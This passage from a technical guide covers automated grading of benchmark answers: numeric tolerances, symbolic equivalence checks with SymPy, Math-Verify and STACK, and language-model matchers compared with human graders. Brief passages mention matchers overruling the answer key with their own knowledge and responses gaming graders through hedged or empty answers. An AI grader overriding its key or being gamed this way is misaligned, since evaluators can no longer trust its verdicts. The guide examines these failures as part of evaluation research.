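$$\varepsilon = 0.5 \times 10^{-d}.$$

If the exact value is 2.34567 and the question asks for two decimal places, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.005. The grader accepts 2.35, which is 0.0043 away, and rejects 2.34, which is 0.0057 away and comes from cutting off the digits instead of rounding. It also accepts 2.3457, even though it has four decimal places. If the question is meant to test rounding, the evaluator should round the reference to 2.35 and require exactly that.

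Significant figures are harder, because no single percentage corresponds to them. Half a unit in the third figure is 0.5% of 1.00 but only 0.05% of 9.99. For $n$ significant figures, the grader can calculate an absolute tolerance from each reference,

$$\varepsilon = 0.5 \times 10^{\,k-n+1},$$

where $10^k$ is the largest power of ten that does not exceed $|a|$. For 6,371 and three figures, $k$ is 3 and $\varepsilon$ is 5, so 6,370 is accepted and 6,380 is not.

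Checking the number of significant figures in a response is separate from checking its value, and the digits alone may not be enough to determine that number. STACK's *Numerical answer tests* explains that 10.0 has exactly three significant figures, while 100 could have one, two or three. A strict STACK test counts 100 as having one, while a liberal test accepts it for any of the three. The liberal test also allows some error in the last figure. In one documented example with two significant figures, 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9 and 10 all pass for the same question. I think that is too loose for a benchmark. The instruction "to three significant figures" is usually meant to make answers comparable, so checking the value is enough unless the question is about notation.

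When the answer comes from reading or measuring something, the evaluator can base the tolerance on how much careful people disagree. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) set its tolerance at 2% because people estimating values from charts without printed numbers consistently came that close to the right value. When Masry and colleagues checked each other's questions for ChartQAPro, they treated differences below 1% as agreement on estimated values. Both figures suggest that a 5% tolerance is generous even for bars without labels, though a crowded chart with a coarse axis would need a wider one.

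Some questions need a tolerance because the facts are uncertain. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (2023) allows one year either way for dates, because historians often have only estimates. It allows 10% either way for numbers, so a reference of 10 cm becomes a range from 9 to 11 cm, and a response given as a range can count if it overlaps the reference range by more than half. It would be better to set the date tolerance separately for each question, since one year is reasonable for the founding of a medieval town but also allows 1990 for the fall of the Berlin Wall, which is known to have happened in 1989.

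If the answer is the result of an experiment with random variation, such as the accuracy of a small model after training, the evaluator can repeat the experiment and measure the spread. Suppose five runs give 81.2, 80.6, 81.9, 81.0 and 80.8 per cent. Their mean is $m$ = 81.1 and their standard deviation is $s$ = 0.5. If the results are roughly normally distributed, another correct run will fall within

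$$m \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}}$$

about 95% of the time, where $n$ is the number of runs and $t$, from Student's distribution, is 2.78 for five runs. That gives 81.1 ± 1.5, or 79.6 to 82.6. CORE-Bench, a test in which AI agents rerun the code of published papers, uses intervals of this kind.

The method still rejects about one correct run in twenty. It also accepts a much wider range of answers when there are few runs. With three runs and the same standard deviation, the margin would be 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 with five runs.

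After choosing a tolerance, an evaluator can rescore the stored responses at other tolerances to see whether the ranking changes. *ChartAgent* did this for the ten best models on one chart benchmark, using six tolerances from 0.1% to 15%. Accuracy rose as the tolerance widened, but the same system came first at every tolerance. If a system led at 5% but not at 3%, its lead would deserve much less trust.

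### How a program compares two expressions

Many answers in mathematics contain variables, roots or functions, so the grader needs algebra as well as arithmetic. Most graders written in Python use SymPy, a free library for symbolic mathematics. These graders first parse the text into a tree that records which operation applies to which parts. The plain text "x/2" and the LaTeX "\frac{x}{2}" then become the same tree, in which x is divided by 2.

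Identical trees mean equal expressions, but equal expressions can have different trees. $(x+1)^2$ is a power of a sum, while $x^2+2x+1$ is a sum of three terms. SymPy's *Gotchas*, part of its tutorial, warns that the library's ordinary equality sign compares trees and therefore returns "False" for this pair. The tutorial recommends subtracting one expression from the other and simplifying the result:

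$$(x+1)^2 - (x^2+2x+1) = 0, \qquad (x+1)^2 - (x^2-2x+1) = 4x.$$

The difference between the first two expressions is zero, so they are equal. In the second pair, the difference is $4x$, which is zero only when $x$ is zero, so the expressions are different.

A program can also compare two expressions by substituting numbers for the variables. To compare $\cos^2 x - \sin^2 x$ with $\cos 2x$, it might try $x = 1$, get −0.41615 from both, and then try more values. A clear disagreement at even one value where both expressions are defined proves that they differ. Agreement is weaker evidence, because random numerical testing "doesn't prove two expressions are equal", as the SymPy developer Meurer writes in *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy*.

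When two expressions agree at the values tested, the strength of that evidence depends on the expressions and the values. $\sqrt{x^2}$ and $x$ agree for every positive number but give 3 and −3 at $x = -3$, so a grader that tests only positive numbers will miss the difference. The test is much better for polynomials. Two different polynomials in $x$ of degree 4 or less can agree at no more than four values, so a whole number picked at random from 1 to 1,000 fails to expose the difference at most 0.4% of the time. If two such polynomials agree at five different values, they are equal.

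### How Math-Verify works

Math-Verify combines these checks in three stages. In the extraction stage, it tries a list of patterns from the most specific to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, the library starts with the last match and returns the first one it can convert to a SymPy expression. Before version 0.4.1, a bug made the library combine multiple boxed answers, so if a model boxed 1, then revised its answer and boxed 2, the library extracted "1,2".

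During parsing, the library removes units, converts percentages, reduces "x = 1" to 1, and repairs some faulty LaTeX, such as a fraction without its braces. Hugging Face recommends turning off the LaTeX repair when the grader supplies rewards for training, so that the model learns to write valid LaTeX.

In the comparison stage, Math-Verify runs the fastest tests first, comparing the cleaned strings and then the trees. For numbers, it checks whether the values agree to a set precision and whether their difference simplifies to zero. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, which builds on the library, rounds to six decimal places by default, so it accepts 0.333333 as equal to 1/3 but not 0.333.

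Rounding to six decimal places applies an absolute tolerance, so the grader can't distinguish very small numbers. Planck's constant, about $6.6 \times 10^{-34}$ in SI units, rounds to 0, and so does any wrong answer that is small enough, so the grader accepts it. An evaluator who uses such a grader for physics should check very small reference answers separately with a relative tolerance.

Other kinds of mathematical object need their own idea of equality.

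| Type | Equal | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Set | {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} and {4, 3, 2, 1} | {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} |
| Interval | (1, 2) and 1 < x < 2 | (1, 2) and [1, 2] |
| Tuple | (1/2, 3) and (0.5, 3) | (1, 2) and (2, 1) |
| Matrix | Same shape, equal entries | A row and a column with the same entries |
| Equation | x + 2y = 3 and 2x + 4y = 6 | x + 2y = 3 and x + 2y = 4 |

Sets have no order, so the grader has to match each member of the response with a member of the reference. This is easy with exact values but harder with a tolerance. Suppose the reference is {1.00, 1.08}, the response is {1.04, 0.96} and the tolerance is 0.05. If the grader pairs 1.04 with 1.00, it has to pair 0.96 with 1.08, and the answer fails. If it pairs 1.04 with 1.08 and 0.96 with 1.00, the answer passes. A grader that takes the first match it finds can therefore reject a correct set, and the result may depend on the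 order in which the model listed the members.

The notation "(1, 2)" can mean the open interval between 1 and 2 or the point with those coordinates. The grader can only determine from the question whether "(2, 1)" is a different point or a badly written interval, so the answer key should store each answer's type. The type is especially important with Math-Verify, which has been able to compare tuples with sets since version 0.4.0. This helps when a model lists the solutions of an equation in round brackets but is risky when the answer is a point.

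Intervals and inequalities can describe the same set, but Math-Verify's verdict depends on which one is the reference. It accepts the answer (1, 2) when the reference is 1 < x < 2, but rejects the answer 1 < x < 2 when the reference is (1, 2), unless the evaluator changes a setting. Hugging Face chose this behavior because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise copy the inequality from the question and be marked right. However, this also rejects correct solutions written as inequalities. Because the order matters, an evaluator who swaps the reference and the response gets some wrong verdicts without any error message.

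For equations, STACK has an elegant test. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* move everything to one side and divide one equation's expression by the other's. For the equations in the table, that gives

$$\frac{x+2y-3}{2x+4y-6} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The result is a plain number, so the equations have the same solutions, and the program can establish this without solving them. The test also counts repeated roots, so it treats $(x-2)^2 = 0$ and $x = 2$ as different even though 2 is the only solution of both. Their ratio is $x-2$, which is not a plain number. A benchmark that asks only for the solutions would have to accept either equation.

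### When the program cannot tell

In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no program can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all $x$. The class consists of expressions built from the rational numbers, $\pi$, $\ln 2$ and a variable $x$ by adding, subtracting, multiplying and nesting, with the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so no grader can always finish with the right answer for every pair in this class.

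The theorem does not apply to simpler classes of expressions. A program can always tell whether two fractions are equal by cross-multiplying, or whether two polynomials with rational coefficients are equal by expanding them and comparing the coefficients. Most answers to school and competition problems are probably about that simple. According to SymPy's tutorial, no program can decide equality for all expressions, but checking whether the difference simplifies to zero works quite well for most common ones.

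Graders fail much earlier than the theorem requires, because their simplifiers don't know every trick. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* give an example from the sixteenth-century mathematician Cardano:

$$\sqrt[3]{\sqrt{108}+10} - \sqrt[3]{\sqrt{108}-10} = 2.$$

The two cube roots are $\sqrt3+1$ and $\sqrt3-1$, as cubing them confirms, so the difference is exactly 2. Maxima, the algebra program inside STACK, cannot establish this. STACK's documentation suggests adding a numerical test in such cases, and here even a pocket calculator gives 2.000. STACK also treats the sets $\{-\sqrt2/\sqrt3\}$ and $\{-2/\sqrt6\}$ as different, although their only members are equal, because it compares sets by writing them in a standard form that leaves these roots unchanged.

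Other comparisons are possible but take too long. $(x-a)^{6000}$ equals $(a-x)^{6000}$ because the exponent is even, but a program that expands both must write out thousands of terms. Graders stop after a time limit, which is 30 seconds by default in CAMEL-AI's version of Math-Verify and 5 seconds in *MathRubric*, another program built on the same library. A comparison that takes ten seconds could pass in one and fail in the other, and the verdict might change from day to day on a busy computer. COBI Inc's *math grader* avoids some timeouts by not evaluating expressions with too many unknowns or with patterns known to cause trouble.

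A grader that marks every timeout as wrong rejects more correct answers, mainly from models that leave their answers unsimplified. Algebra programs can often report that they could not decide whether two expressions are equal. In that case, SymPy's `equals` returns `None`, according to SymPy's *Development Tips*, and the Wolfram Language's `Equal` returns the comparison unevaluated. A grader should keep this undecided result instead of converting it to 0. Math-Verify hides many of its internal errors by default, but since version 0.8.0 an evaluator can set `raise_on_error` to see them.

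If a pair is still undecided, the grader should next evaluate both expressions to many more digits than usual, at several values if they contain variables. A clear difference shows that the expressions are unequal. Close agreement nearly always means that they are equal, but $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$, for example, differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot tell the two apart because they have 18 digits before the decimal point. Someone should read the few pairs that remain and, as Balunović and colleagues do, correct any parser errors, so that the same form is handled correctly next time.

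Evaluators should also report how many pairs stayed undecided for each model, because dropping those questions from the denominator can distort a comparison.

### The right value in the wrong form

Suppose a question asks for 12/36 in lowest terms, and the model answers "12/36". Every test described so far accepts the answer because its value is right, although the model has not reduced the fraction. The same happens whenever the task is to rewrite a number or expression. For example, a model asked for the prime factors of 1,617 can answer "1617" and be marked correct.

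STACK tests value and form separately, and a teacher can combine the tests. STACK's *Algebraic Form* describes the LowestTerms test, which checks whether the fractions in an answer are fully reduced, without using the teacher's answer. The table shows how LowestTerms works with AlgEquiv, STACK's usual test for equal value, when the right answer is 1/3.

| Response | Equal to 1/3? | In lowest terms? | Verdict |
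|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | yes | yes | Correct |
| 12/36 | yes | no | Right value, wrong form |
| 2/5 | no | yes | Wrong value |
| 2/4 | no | no | Wrong value and form |

A form test can be stricter or looser than its name suggests. In the examples on STACK's *LowestTerms* page, the test accepts the decimal 0.5, which contains no fraction to reduce, so a teacher who wants a fraction has to add another test. The test rejects $1/\sqrt3$ because it also requires a denominator without roots. An evaluator who borrows it for a benchmark should decide whether to reject $1/\sqrt3$, since "lowest terms" does not obviously forbid it.

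Some questions need a test that is looser than identical text but stricter than equal value. When a student is asked to expand $(x+1)^2$, the teacher will accept the terms of $x^2+2x+1$ in any order but may not accept $x^2+x+x+1$. STACK's EqualComAss test ignores the order and grouping of terms but does no arithmetic, so it accepts $x+y$ for $y+x$ and rejects $x+x$ for $2x$.

| Response | Equal value? | Expanded? | Accepted by EqualComAss? |
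|---|---|---|---|
| $(x+1)^2$ | yes | no | no |
| $x^2+x+x+1$ | yes | yes | no |
| $2x+x^2+1$ | yes | yes | yes |

Teachers can loosen this test one rule at a time. STACK's *Rule-based answer tests* gives the example of factoring 1,617, where the reference answer is $3^1 \times 7^2 \times 11^1$. If a teacher adds the rule that a number to the first power equals itself, the grader also accepts $3 \times 7^2 \times 11$. With two more rules, it accepts $2^0 \times 3^1 \times 5^0 \times 7^2 \times 11^1$, an odd form that shows the same knowledge. It still rejects "1617" because none of these rules allows it to multiply the factors together.

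For a benchmark, form should count only if the question asks for it. COBI's grader breaks this rule by requiring a whole number whenever the reference is one. It does not simplify the response, so it rejects "6/3" for 2 even if the question doesn't ask for a simplified answer. Math-Verify alone can make the opposite mistake on questions that say "factor", "expand", "simplify" or "give an exact value", by accepting an expression copied from the question or a rounded decimal. An evaluator can search for those words, add a form test to the key for each question that contains one, and record the verdicts on value and form separately, so that "12/36" for 1/3 counts as a correct value in an unreduced form.

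## Using a language model to match answers to the key

A list of acceptable forms misses rare wordings, and computer algebra helps only with mathematics. A language model can handle many of the remaining cases. It can match "Sam Clemens, the riverboat pilot turned novelist" to "Samuel Langhorne Clemens", even if nobody foresaw that phrase. But it makes errors that a list would not, and its grading can change when someone rewords its instructions.

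### Matching and judging

A language model can grade a response with or without the reference answer. A matcher reads the question, the reference and the response, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. A judge without a reference reads only the question and the response, so it has to know or work out the right answer itself. In the notation used earlier, the judge has to decide whether $R \in A_Q$. Chandak and colleagues write the matcher's task as

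$$R \equiv a \quad \text{given } Q,$$

which means that the response $R$ and the reference $a$ are equivalent as answers to the question $Q$.

Matching an answer to a reference is usually easier than judging it without one, because the model doesn't have to solve the problem. It can match 4.2 kJ to 4,200 J without being able to do the thermodynamics. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on 2,000 responses, half of them correct, each labelled by at least two people. Qwen3-32B gave the right verdict on 95.8% of them with the reference and 78.9% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 92.0% with the reference, about 12 points more than the best of the twelve models scored without one.

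When a question has many right answers, matching an answer to a reference can be harder than checking it directly. Suppose a question asks for a network of points and lines that contains a loop. A short program can find a loop in any network, but a matcher with one stored example would have to reject every correct network that differs from it. Even recognising the same network with its points relabelled can take more work than finding the loop. For such questions, the evaluator should check for the required property instead. Chandak and colleagues also exclude translation, summarisation, proofs and programming from answer matching, because one reference cannot represent all good responses.

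### Writing the matcher's prompt

A matcher's prompt has to contain the answer key and the rules for applying it. The table shows a possible prompt for the Tom Sawyer question.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the response agrees with the answer key. Do not answer the question yourself. |
| Question | Who wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Reference | A1: Samuel Langhorne Clemens |
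| Other accepted forms | A2: Mark Twain. A3: Samuel Clemens. A4: Clemens. Accept other names for the same man. |
| Forms to refuse | R1: Samuel Twain. R2: Mark Clemens. R3: Samuel. |
| Extra detail | Ignore detail that does not change who the answer names. |
| Hedging | Mark the response incorrect if it offers two different people. |
| Contradiction | If the response withdraws an answer, use the one that replaces it. If the working and the final answer differ, use the final answer. |
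| Verdict | CORRECT, INCORRECT or UNCLEAR, then the code of the form that decided it. |

The matcher needs the question because the same words can be right for one question and wrong for another. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed the question from their matcher's input, its accuracy on questions about a passage fell from 89.2% to 84.2%. On mathematics it stayed at 93.9%, probably because two equal expressions are usually equal whatever the question was.

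The evaluator can paste the list of acceptable forms into the prompt. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) put all the accepted answers to each question in their matcher's prompt. The list can be closed, so that the matcher only looks for the listed forms inside a longer response, or open, so that the forms serve as examples. With an open list, the matcher accepts more correct answers but relies more on its own knowledge. If the question asks for the author's real name, the evaluator has to move "Mark Twain" to the list of forms to refuse. Otherwise, a matcher that can connect the pen name to the real name will probably accept it.

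A rule that allows extra detail can accept wrong answers. In the prompt that Chandak and colleagues used, a response must contain at least as much information as the reference but may be more specific, for example "Labrador" when the reference is "dog". A vaguer answer therefore fails, which seems right. But if the dog was a poodle, "Labrador" is wrong, and they instructed the matcher not to assess correctness. An evaluator who knows the breed should put it in the key. If nobody knows it, UNCLEAR is a better verdict than CORRECT.

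The prompt used by Chandak and colleagues lets a response include "additional possible correct answers". This makes sense if all of them are correct, but it conflicts with the SimpleQA rule against naming two footballers when only one scored. Chandak and colleagues mention vague and multiple answers as possible ways to game a matcher but did not test them.

Long responses often contain a correct result somewhere in the working. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark a response wrong if it derived the right result but gave a wrong final answer. Their benchmark is also called *VerifyBench*, but it is separate from the one above. Its responses averaged 4,553 tokens, so without this rule a matcher would have many chances to find the reference answer.

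It is better to compare numbers with a program than with a language model. The prompt from Chandak and colleagues accepts any number within about 1% of the reference, which causes the same problems with years and zeros as other relative tolerances. An evaluator who still uses a language model to match numbers should at least replace the 1% rule in the prompt with the tolerance chosen for that question.

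The evaluator must also allow the matcher enough output tokens to reach a verdict. When Li and colleagues limited the output to 8 tokens, the Qwen3 models returned no valid verdicts because they write out their reasoning first. However, when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared direct verdicts with verdicts after written reasoning for Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models, the reasoning did not improve accuracy.

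### Comparing matchers with human graders

Chandak and colleagues turned two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, into free-answer tests by removing the options and keeping the correct one as the reference. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 graduate-level science questions, so they used them all. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, many of which make no sense without the options (such as "Which of the following is correct?"), so they had DeepSeek V3 rate how well each question stood alone, kept about 5,500, and sampled 800 of those across subjects.

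GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B each answered 200 of the MMLU-Pro questions and all of GPQA-Diamond, which gave about 800 responses per test. Two of the researchers independently compared every response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators where necessary. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer.

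To compare graders, they used Scott's $\pi$, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Let $P_o$ be the share of responses on which two graders agree, and let $p$ and $q$ be the shares that each marks correct. Then

$$\pi = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}, \qquad P_e=\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2+\left(1-\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2.$$

$P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if both graders marked answers correct at the same average rate. A $\pi$ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct. A grader that marks every answer correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its $\pi$ is −0.18. A grader that also marks 70% correct and agrees with the truth on 95% of responses has a $\pi$ of 0.88.

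On both tests, the better matchers agreed with a human grader about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference answer did clearly worse. The two strongest of these were DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and over 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

The differences are clearest in the mathematics results. Chandak and colleagues graded Qwen2.5-7B's responses to the hardest problems in MATH, using Math-Verify's output as the ground truth instead of human grades.

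| Way of grading | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with the model judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Picking the option to which the model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |

The two DeepSeek rows are for the same model grading the same responses, so the gap between 0.98 and 0.72 comes from the reference answer and the instructions that go with it. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters also did much better than a judge with 671 billion. The 0.98 measures agreement with Math-Verify, a good program that still makes errors, so agreement with human graders could be slightly higher or lower.

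On the other two tests, the human graders, like the matchers, compared responses with the reference, because few people could have solved such varied questions. If a reference was wrong, a matcher that followed it agreed with the humans, while a judge that found the correct answer did not. This gives matchers some advantage, though wrong references would have to be common to explain a gap of this size.

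A more serious limit is that the results cover only questions that both graders considered specific and uniquely answerable, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. This filter removed many of the law, psychology and history questions. Chandak and colleagues say their results do not apply to questions with several correct answers, unless the key lists as many of those answers as possible. A matcher that works well on "Which enzyme is missing?" may do worse on a question like "Why did the treaty fail?", which can have several correct answers.

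### Free answers and multiple choice

Multiple choice avoids the matching problem, but it measures a different skill. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give 10%, and 83% on a version of TruthfulQA with two options. In one MMLU-Pro question about entropy, nine options had the unit J/K and the correct one was 0 with no unit, so a model could pick it as the odd one out without knowing any physics.

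Removing the multiple-choice options lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20%, and the best of 17 models then scored about 60%. The rankings also changed. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while some open models, including R1-Distill Llama 70B and WizardLM 2, fell. Matching added little to the total cost, because models wrote shorter responses without the options. With a cheap matcher, the free-answer test could cost less than the multiple-choice one.

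Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) later found a similar drop but no change in the models' ranking. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, they asked six chatbots about one day's BBC news with and without answer options. Over 850 pairs of responses, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the matcher. Accuracy fell by 22 points for GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, and by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

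The two results are compatible, since a group of 17 models has many more with similar scores than a group of six. The tasks also differ, because the chatbots could search the web and most of their errors came from finding the wrong source or too little relevant material. Multiple choice may therefore be good enough to rank a few models of clearly different strength, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they would answer correctly without options.

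### Matchers for mathematics, reading and science

Luong and colleagues grade IMO-AnswerBench, their benchmark of olympiad problems, by prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the final answer from a full solution and compare it with the reference answer. They checked this grader against human grades for 800 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

| Human grade | Grader said correct | Grader said wrong |
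|---|---|---|
| Correct | 517 | 8 |
| Wrong | 1 | 274 |

The false rejection rate is 1.5% and the false acceptance rate is 0.4%, for an overall accuracy of 98.9%. With only 275 wrong answers, the actual false acceptance rate could be as high as about 2%. Both models that wrote the solutions were strong, and one was also the grader, so the rates may differ for models that write less clearly. Luong and colleagues trusted a similar grader less for proofs and relied on human experts for their main proof results.

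A matcher can also be small enough to run on a laptop. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter encoder, a type of language model that reads text and outputs a score instead of writing a reply. They trained it on about a million examples, each with a question, a reference, a response and a verdict from a larger model. Training took about 20 GPU hours, and grading one response takes about 0.2 seconds on an ordinary Apple processor.

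| Type of question | Pattern rules | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% |

On the MATH benchmark, the encoder was about as accurate (93.7%) as Qwen-3 14B (93.6%) and Gemma-3 12B (94.1%), which are about 60 times larger. On SQuAD, it scored 89.3%, while both larger models scored 81.1%. Some of that lead may come from using the same model to label the training and test examples. The encoder could learn that model's labelling patterns, including its mistakes, while the other matchers could not.

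Accuracy alone can also make a matcher look better than it is on a hard test. On AIME 2024, where most answers were wrong, BLEURT, an older measure of text similarity, scored 80.0%, apparently by rejecting nearly everything. The encoder scored 89.8%. Its accuracy also varied with the model it graded, and on mathematics it was 98.5% for EuroLLM 1.7B and 81.4% for Ministral-3 3B. An evaluator comparing those two models would need to know whether the encoder's errors were mostly wrong answers accepted or correct answers rejected.

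Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy as a matcher was 96.9% on whole numbers, 87.1% on answers with several values and 78.1% on equations. Matchers often rejected a set because its members were in a different order, or an expression because it wasn't simplified. A program handles both cases easily, so mathematical answers still benefit from the symbolic checks described in the previous section.

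Li and colleagues compared general language models with matchers trained specifically for this task. Their test has almost 4,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with responses from one model, QwQ-32B. The table shows three matchers that read the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens. The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures, assuming that about half of the responses were correct.

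| Matcher | Accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Rejected in mathematics | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I (specialised) | 90.1% | 14.5% | 44.2% | about 5% |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 91.1% | 6.3% | 19.9% | about 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (general) | 81.9% | 6.5% | 21.3% | about 30% |

Qwen3-14B, a general model, was slightly more accurate overall than any specialised matcher in this setting. Li and colleagues' conclusion that general models are more inclusive is therefore better supported than their conclusion that specialised matchers are more accurate. Qwen3-14B's accuracy also varied by subject, from 84.3% in biology to 97.0% in physics, so a matcher that has worked well in one science still needs checking in another.

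### Where matchers go wrong

When strong matchers disagree, the answer is more often wrong than right. Yan and colleagues built a harder test from responses on which five good matchers had split three to two. People labelled 709 of its 1,000 responses as wrong. Yan and colleagues observed that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers. The best matcher, GPT-4o, was right on 72.6%, barely more than the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting everything. These are the most disputed cases out of about 1.45 million responses, so we can infer little from that figure about ordinary ones.

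With the error rates of the 32-billion-parameter matcher in the last table, a true gap of 60 points between a weak model and a strong one would be measured as about 38. Language model graders have also sometimes accepted responses with no content. Graders do not always lean toward accepting wrong answers, though. The IMO-AnswerBench grader rejected eight correct answers and accepted only one wrong one.

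**Sensitivity to wording.** In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each grading prompt that human readers considered largely equivalent. One set of prompts asked a model to score an answer's correctness against a reference from 1 to 5. Agreement between the five versions, measured with Fleiss' $\kappa$, averaged 0.47 across five models, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. Human annotators working from reworded instructions on a mix of tasks reached 0.80.

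The wording of the prompt also affected the ranking of four models on SQuAD questions. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to last. Each run had only 100 answers, and models of similar strength easily change rank.

Scores from 1 to 5 allow more disagreement than right-or-wrong verdicts, since this measure counts a 4 and a 5 as a full disagreement. For yes-or-no questions about the quality of a conversation, the original prompt produced the majority verdict 94.7% of the time. But agreement corrected for chance was low for these questions too, so using two-way verdicts does not remove the problem. An evaluator can reword the matcher's prompt a few times, regrade the stored responses and check whether the models' ranking changes.

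**Overruling the reference.** A matcher may grade from its own knowledge when that conflicts with the reference. In the entropy question above, a gas expands slowly at constant temperature, and the reference for the total entropy change is 0 because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's gain and answered 2.89 J/K. A matcher that made the same mistake might accept this answer and reject a response of 0.

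Chandak and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the matcher in the prompt to check only for a match. None of the studies above counted how often matchers ignore such an instruction. An evaluator can find out by giving the matcher some deliberately false references and checking whether its verdicts follow them.

Sometimes the matcher correctly disagrees with the key. It should still grade by the key and flag the possible error in a separate field for a person to review. If the key is wrong, that person can correct it for every model at once. A matcher that overrides the key on its own may do so for one model's response and not for another's.

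### Making the verdicts more reliable

Chandak and colleagues argue that matching became a good replacement for multiple choice only with recent models, because older models were poor matchers. Most of the error rates above come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so today's best models should do better on the same responses. But the responses are changing too, and a model that did well on an old test of matchers may not have a low error rate on new responses. Subasic and colleagues tested sensitivity to prompt wording mainly on older models, and newer ones may still be sensitive to it.

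If a company changes or withdraws a matching model that evaluators use over the internet, new scores become hard to compare with old ones. Chandak and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree on one open model and run it at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output. The prompt also needs to stay fixed. When Chandak and colleagues switched the matcher among DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B, no graded model's rank changed significantly, so which good matcher evaluators choose may matter less than using the same one throughout.

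Suzgun and colleagues used matchers from three companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro). All three gave the same verdict on 805 of 850 responses, leaving 45 for a person to check. If each matcher accepted 5% of wrong answers and their errors were independent, a majority vote would accept only 0.7%. In practice, the matchers will share some errors because their training is similar, and neither a vote nor a review of disagreements can catch an error that all three make. A person should therefore also read a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

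A second matcher also shows which results are too small to trust. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tested a method for deciding when a model should revise its answer. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the method raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.19 points in three set-ups. All three gains were statistically significant with the first matcher, but only one was with the second. A person who graded a sample without seeing the first matcher's grades agreed with 93.2% of them on the original answers and 91.6% on the revised ones, so gains this small could be expected to depend on the matcher.

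**Citing the matched form.** The last line of the prompt above asks for the code of the form that decided the verdict. The matcher can also copy the words it matched in the response. A program can then check that the code exists, that it belongs to an accepted form and that the copied words appear in the response. For "The novel is by Mark Twain", a valid record is CORRECT, A2, "Mark Twain". If a response contains no answer, the matcher has nothing to copy, and the program can send any CORRECT verdict to a person.

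Correct answers in forms that nobody listed need a separate code, such as NEW. People should check these verdicts most, because they depend most on the matcher's own knowledge, and can add any form they confirm to the list. None of the studies above tested requiring the matcher to cite a form, and a matcher could still cite a listed form that the response mentions only to reject, as in "not Mark Twain but Bret Harte". But the record shows what the matcher relied on, so a person can check a verdict in seconds without reading thousands of tokens of reasoning.

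## Choosing how strict the grading should be

Someone has to decide how much a response may differ from the key, whether a program or a language model compares them. Stricter rules accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones, so the right level of strictness depends on what the score is for.

### Ten responses under three graders

Suppose a test asks who wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, which three countries are the Baltic states, and which city has the Prado museum. The key lists the usual forms of Mark Twain's name, "Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania" and "Madrid". Three graders mark the same ten responses:

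- **Strict:** the whole response must equal a listed form.
- **Moderate:** any wording of the complete answer will do, but a second candidate or a false statement makes the response wrong.
- **Lenient:** the response passes if it contains part of the right answer or is compatible with it.

The second column gives the true verdict for a test of knowledge. In such a test, a response is correct if it gives a complete answer and commits to it, even if it also contains a mistake about something else.

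| Response | Correct? | Strict | Moderate | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Twain | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| Twain, the humorist from Missouri | yes | reject | accept | accept |
| Mark Twain, who was born in Ohio | yes | reject | reject | accept |
| Mark Twain or Bret Harte | no | reject | reject | accept |
| Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia | yes | reject | accept | accept |
| Estonia and Latvia | no | reject | reject | accept |
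| Madrid | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| In Madrid, near the Retiro park | yes | reject | accept | accept |
| Spain | no | reject | reject | accept |
| Barcelona | no | reject | reject | reject |
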